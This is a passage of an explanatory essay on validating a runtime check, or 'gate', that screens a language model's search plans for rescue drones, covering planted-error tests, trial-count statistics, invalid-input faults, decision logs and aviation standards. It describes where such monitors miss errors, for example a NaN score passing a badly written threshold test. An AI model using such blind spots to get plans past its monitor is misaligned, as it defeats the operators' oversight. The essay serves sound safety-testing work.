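Experts also mislabel plans, and a few mistakes can ruin the measurement when wrong plans are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans are wrong, and an expert mislabels 5% of the wrong plans and 5% of the sound ones. The expert then labels 95 plans as wrong, but about half of them are sound. A perfect gate would accept those sound plans, so it would appear to miss 50% of errors. Using only labels on which two experts agreed would reduce that figure to 5%, provided that the experts' mistakes were unrelated.

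Testers can avoid most of this problem by using *planted errors*. They take a plan that experts consider sound and introduce a known mistake, for example by replacing Trail-10 with a wood across an unbridged river. The Notre Dame tests varied the images, weather and drones, but did not alter the model's plans. Planting errors in the plans would give testers hundreds of wrong decisions without having to wait for the model to make them.

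The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A gate built on walking times should easily catch the wood across the river. It is more likely to miss a plausible trail near the last known point that the model chose because it misread the clue. Testers should therefore report a separate missed-error rate for each kind of error, because an overall figure could hide a serious weakness. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which cars' automatic emergency brakes gave some protection from rear-end crashes but none from side-on crashes at junctions.

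Testers can also look for some faults without labels. For example, adding a river with no bridge between the last known point and an area should never make that area easier to reach. If the software's reachability value rises, something is wrong with the model, even if testers don't know the correct value. This method, called *metamorphic testing*, would suit the Notre Dame missions because they already vary one condition at a time.

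### Complete missions and a fair comparison

A test of single decisions can't measure how a check affects a whole search. If the check rejects a plan, the drone searches somewhere else, which changes its battery level, the map and the clues it finds next. A test over a complete mission can show whether the check shortens the time to find the person, how much flight time it saves and how often it interrupts the operator.

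Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues used written missions because a realistic mission in their simulator takes between 15 minutes and more than an hour. Simulating 300 missions would take 75 hours at 15 minutes each, or 300 hours at an hour each. Split across five computers, 300 hours of simulation would take about two and a half days, which is slow but feasible for a research group.

The team could run each mission twice from the same starting conditions, once with the check and once without it. It would also learn a lot from some simpler alternatives:

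- A distance rule that rejects any area the person could not have walked to would show whether the full lost-person model adds anything.
- A random gate that accepts the same share of plans would show how much the evidence contributes. A gate that accepts 53% of plans at random also stops 47% of the wrong ones. If the real gate stops 60% of them at the same acceptance rate, its evidence accounts for only 13 percentage points.
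- A language model that reviews its own plan would provide the comparison with self-critique that the group has not yet made.

### How many trials a low error rate needs

Suppose a check has a missed-error rate of *p* and testers give it *n* wrong plans, each an independent trial. The probability that it catches all of them is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A check that misses 1% of errors (*p*) has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 trials (*n*) without a miss, and a check with a higher miss rate has a smaller chance. So 300 trials without a miss put the miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For small rates, the number of miss-free trials needed for that confidence is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

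| Missed-error rate to rule out | Wrong plans needed, all caught | Total plans needed if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 580 |
| 1% | 299 | about 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 60,000 |

The last column shows why planted errors are useful. If testers wait for the planner to make its own mistakes, most trials will be sound plans, which cannot show whether the check misses errors.

If the check misses one wrong plan, testers need 473 wrong plans instead of 299 to show that its miss rate is below 1%. They also have to choose the number beforehand, because testers who add trials until the result looks good will get a good result too often.

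The pipeline made no errors on ten irrelevant clues, but by the same calculation, its error rate on such clues could still be as high as 26%. Even this limit assumes that the ten clues were independent trials.

The 350 tests in the Notre Dame experiment are probably not independent of one another. They come from ten missions in five regions, and most tests within a mission share a clue, a missing person and a landscape. The three dismissed clues came from only two missions. In two of the five missions that the paper describes in detail, the hikers also have almost the same equipment, including a purple jacket, orange goggles, a large black backpack and two hiking sticks.

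When trials come in groups of *m* and results within a group have a correlation of *c*, a standard estimate of the number of independent trials they are worth is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,c}$$

The ten Notre Dame missions have 35 tests each. If *c* were 0.3, the 350 tests would provide about as much evidence as 31 independent ones. Even if all 350 had been wrong plans and the gate had caught every one, the missed-error rate could have been as high as 9%. A hundred missions with three or four tests each would therefore provide much better evidence than ten missions with 35.

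For this kind of test, Bloomfield and Rushby also require that the trials be a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use, and that the test set-up reproduce those situations accurately. Ten of the 60 Notre Dame clues were irrelevant, but on a busy trail most of the objects a drone sees may belong to strangers, so a rate measured on those clues may not apply there.

Testing alone can't establish the failure rates that aviation requires for its most serious hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours this way would take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failing.

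Knowledge of the design improves those odds. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers have good reason to be 95% confident that a system contains no faults, *n* hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more. Engineers can't have that confidence in a large neural network, because nobody understands its internal workings well enough. They could have it in the Notre Dame gate, which compares a few numbers with thresholds, and perhaps in the walking-time calculation, but they would struggle to justify it for the network that labels the terrain.

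### Faults in the check

The check is software, so it can contain programming errors. For example, the lost-person model divides each area's score by the total of all scores. If someone enters a last known point hundreds of kilometres away, every score may round to zero. Dividing zero by zero gives "not a number", a special value that makes any comparison with a threshold false.

The published gate accepts a plan only if its rank and ratio *reach* their thresholds, so it would accept nothing in this case. A programmer might instead stop plans whose rank or ratio falls *below* the thresholds and accept the rest. The two versions give the same result for every ordinary number, but the second could accept a plan that has no valid score. Testers would discover the difference only by giving the gate invalid values. They should also test cases where the model crashes, runs out of time or receives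 the name of an area that isn't on the map. For a search plan, the safe result in each case is to alert a person.

Correct code can still implement the wrong rule. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three properties that engineers should verify, which come from a proposed basis for certifying civil aircraft in the United States:

- *Intent*: the specification meets the requirements.
- *Correctness*: the program matches the specification.
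- *Innocuity*: anything in the program that doesn't come from the requirements, such as unused parts of a software library, does no unacceptable harm.

Because the gate's thresholds slide, a program could follow the published formulas exactly and still accept uncertain plans that the group wants an operator to review. The gate therefore needs a separate check that it does what the group intends.

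### Faults in the evidence

Even a faultless check gives bad answers if its evidence is bad. In the broken-glasses example, the input to the Notre Dame triager lists the weather as snow and the temperature as hot. This is probably a slip in an illustration, but a few lines of code could detect such a contradiction and prompt someone to correct it before the pipeline uses the input.

Some problems become visible only over time. Bloomfield and Rushby recount how an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept switching its classification of her among vehicle, "other", bicycle and "unknown", and it never determined her path, so a check that compared the car's route with her predicted path would have had no path to use.

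A search drone could have a similar problem with the position of a clue. If successive estimates put a glove on alternate sides of a river, the gate may accept a search based on one video frame and reject it based on the next. The software should pass on the uncertainty in the position, or wait for the estimates to settle, instead of treating the latest estimate as exact. It should also record the age of each input, since a correct position for another drone or an accurate weather report can be useless an hour later.

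A second check may not solve these problems, since two checks that use the same wrong last known point would both approve the wrong valley. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that no feasible test can show that two systems fail independently.

### Learning from decision logs

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues recommend recording the inputs, rules, confidence and outcome for every approval, rejection and handover to a person. For the search drone, a useful record would contain the proposed area, the clue image, the map before and after the clue, and the three numbers and thresholds the gate used. It should also give the software and language model versions, since engineers can't reproduce a decision without them.

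Harris, whose company tested runtime assurance on a drone controlled by a language model, requires the safety module to log each intervention and the limit that triggered it. This log is enough to investigate false alarms, but an auditor has to examine accepted decisions to find missed errors, because the module doesn't intervene when it misses one. If 1% of accepted decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain three wrong ones on average, and would have a 5% chance of containing none.

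Logs from real searches don't reveal every false alarm. When the gate rejects an area, the drone doesn't search it, so the team may never learn whether the plan was sound. Experts could review a random sample of rejected plans, or a spare drone could sometimes search a rejected area if the flight is safe.

Logs can also reveal a problem before it causes serious harm. Bloomfield and Rushby describe *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the assumptions behind a safety claim still hold. For a self-driving car that should leave pedestrians a one-metre gap, an indicator could count how often the gap is smaller. For the search drone, a team could track how often rescuers find someone in an area that the gate had rejected, and how often operators approve the plans they receive. A sudden rise in approvals might mean that the gate has become too strict, or that operators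 have stopped reading the plans.

### What the standards cover

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues write that safety envelopes have established standards, but that no guidance exists on how to define, validate or assure a Cognition Envelope. Existing standards could still cover parts of one.

**ASTM F3269** is the closest match in structure. This industry standard describes how to use runtime assurance to limit the behaviour of drones and other aircraft that contain functions too complex to verify in the usual way. The title of the 2017 edition referred to the "flight behavior" of unmanned aircraft, while the 2021 revision refers more broadly to the behaviour of aircraft systems. Engineers can easily apply this approach to a geofence or a minimum altitude, because a monitor can measure the limit and a trusted controller can restore safety. A check on reasoning could use the same arrangement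 of planner, monitor and fallback, but the standard can't provide a trusted way to decide where a lost person is.

Following the approach takes a lot of work even for physical limits. Harris's requirements include proof that each recovery manoeuvre brings the drone to a safe state. In September 2025, his company still listed both verification of its runtime-assurance components and routes to certification as future work.

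**UL 4600**, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, could cover more of the reasoning. It relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument that links claims about a system to evidence, and has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators. These claims don't have to concern position or speed. For example, a rescue team could claim that the gate accepts fewer than 1% of unreachable search areas and support this with planted-error tests. However, the standard mainly covers self-driving road vehicles and doesn't set a pass mark for such a claim, so the team would have to choose the 1% limit and defend it.

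**Aviation work on machine learning** mostly concerns the learned components. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In November 2025, it put draft specifications for trustworthy AI out for consultation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in operation. This work is much more relevant to the network that labels terrain and the detector that finds clues than to checking whether a language model has drawn a sensible conclusion from a clue such as a pair of broken glasses.

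The conventional code in the gate could follow DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively associate its lower levels with failure rates between about one in a thousand and one in a million. Meeting the standard would show that the gate's code does what its specification requires, but not that the probability map is accurate.

Aviation authorities may have little reason to go further. Their main concern is harm to other aircraft and to people on the ground, and a drone can search the wrong valley without endangering either. The rescue service has the strongest reason to set a limit on such errors, and it has to decide how many wasted flights and delayed leads it can tolerate.

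Any such limit would apply to a particular combination of planner and check. If the supplier replaces the language model, the new model may make fewer impossible proposals and more plausible mistakes. The gate's overall missed-error rate could then rise even though its code is unchanged and the planner has improved. A rescue service should therefore repeat the tests whenever the model, its prompts or its retrieved guidance changes, and include mistakes that the new model actually makes.
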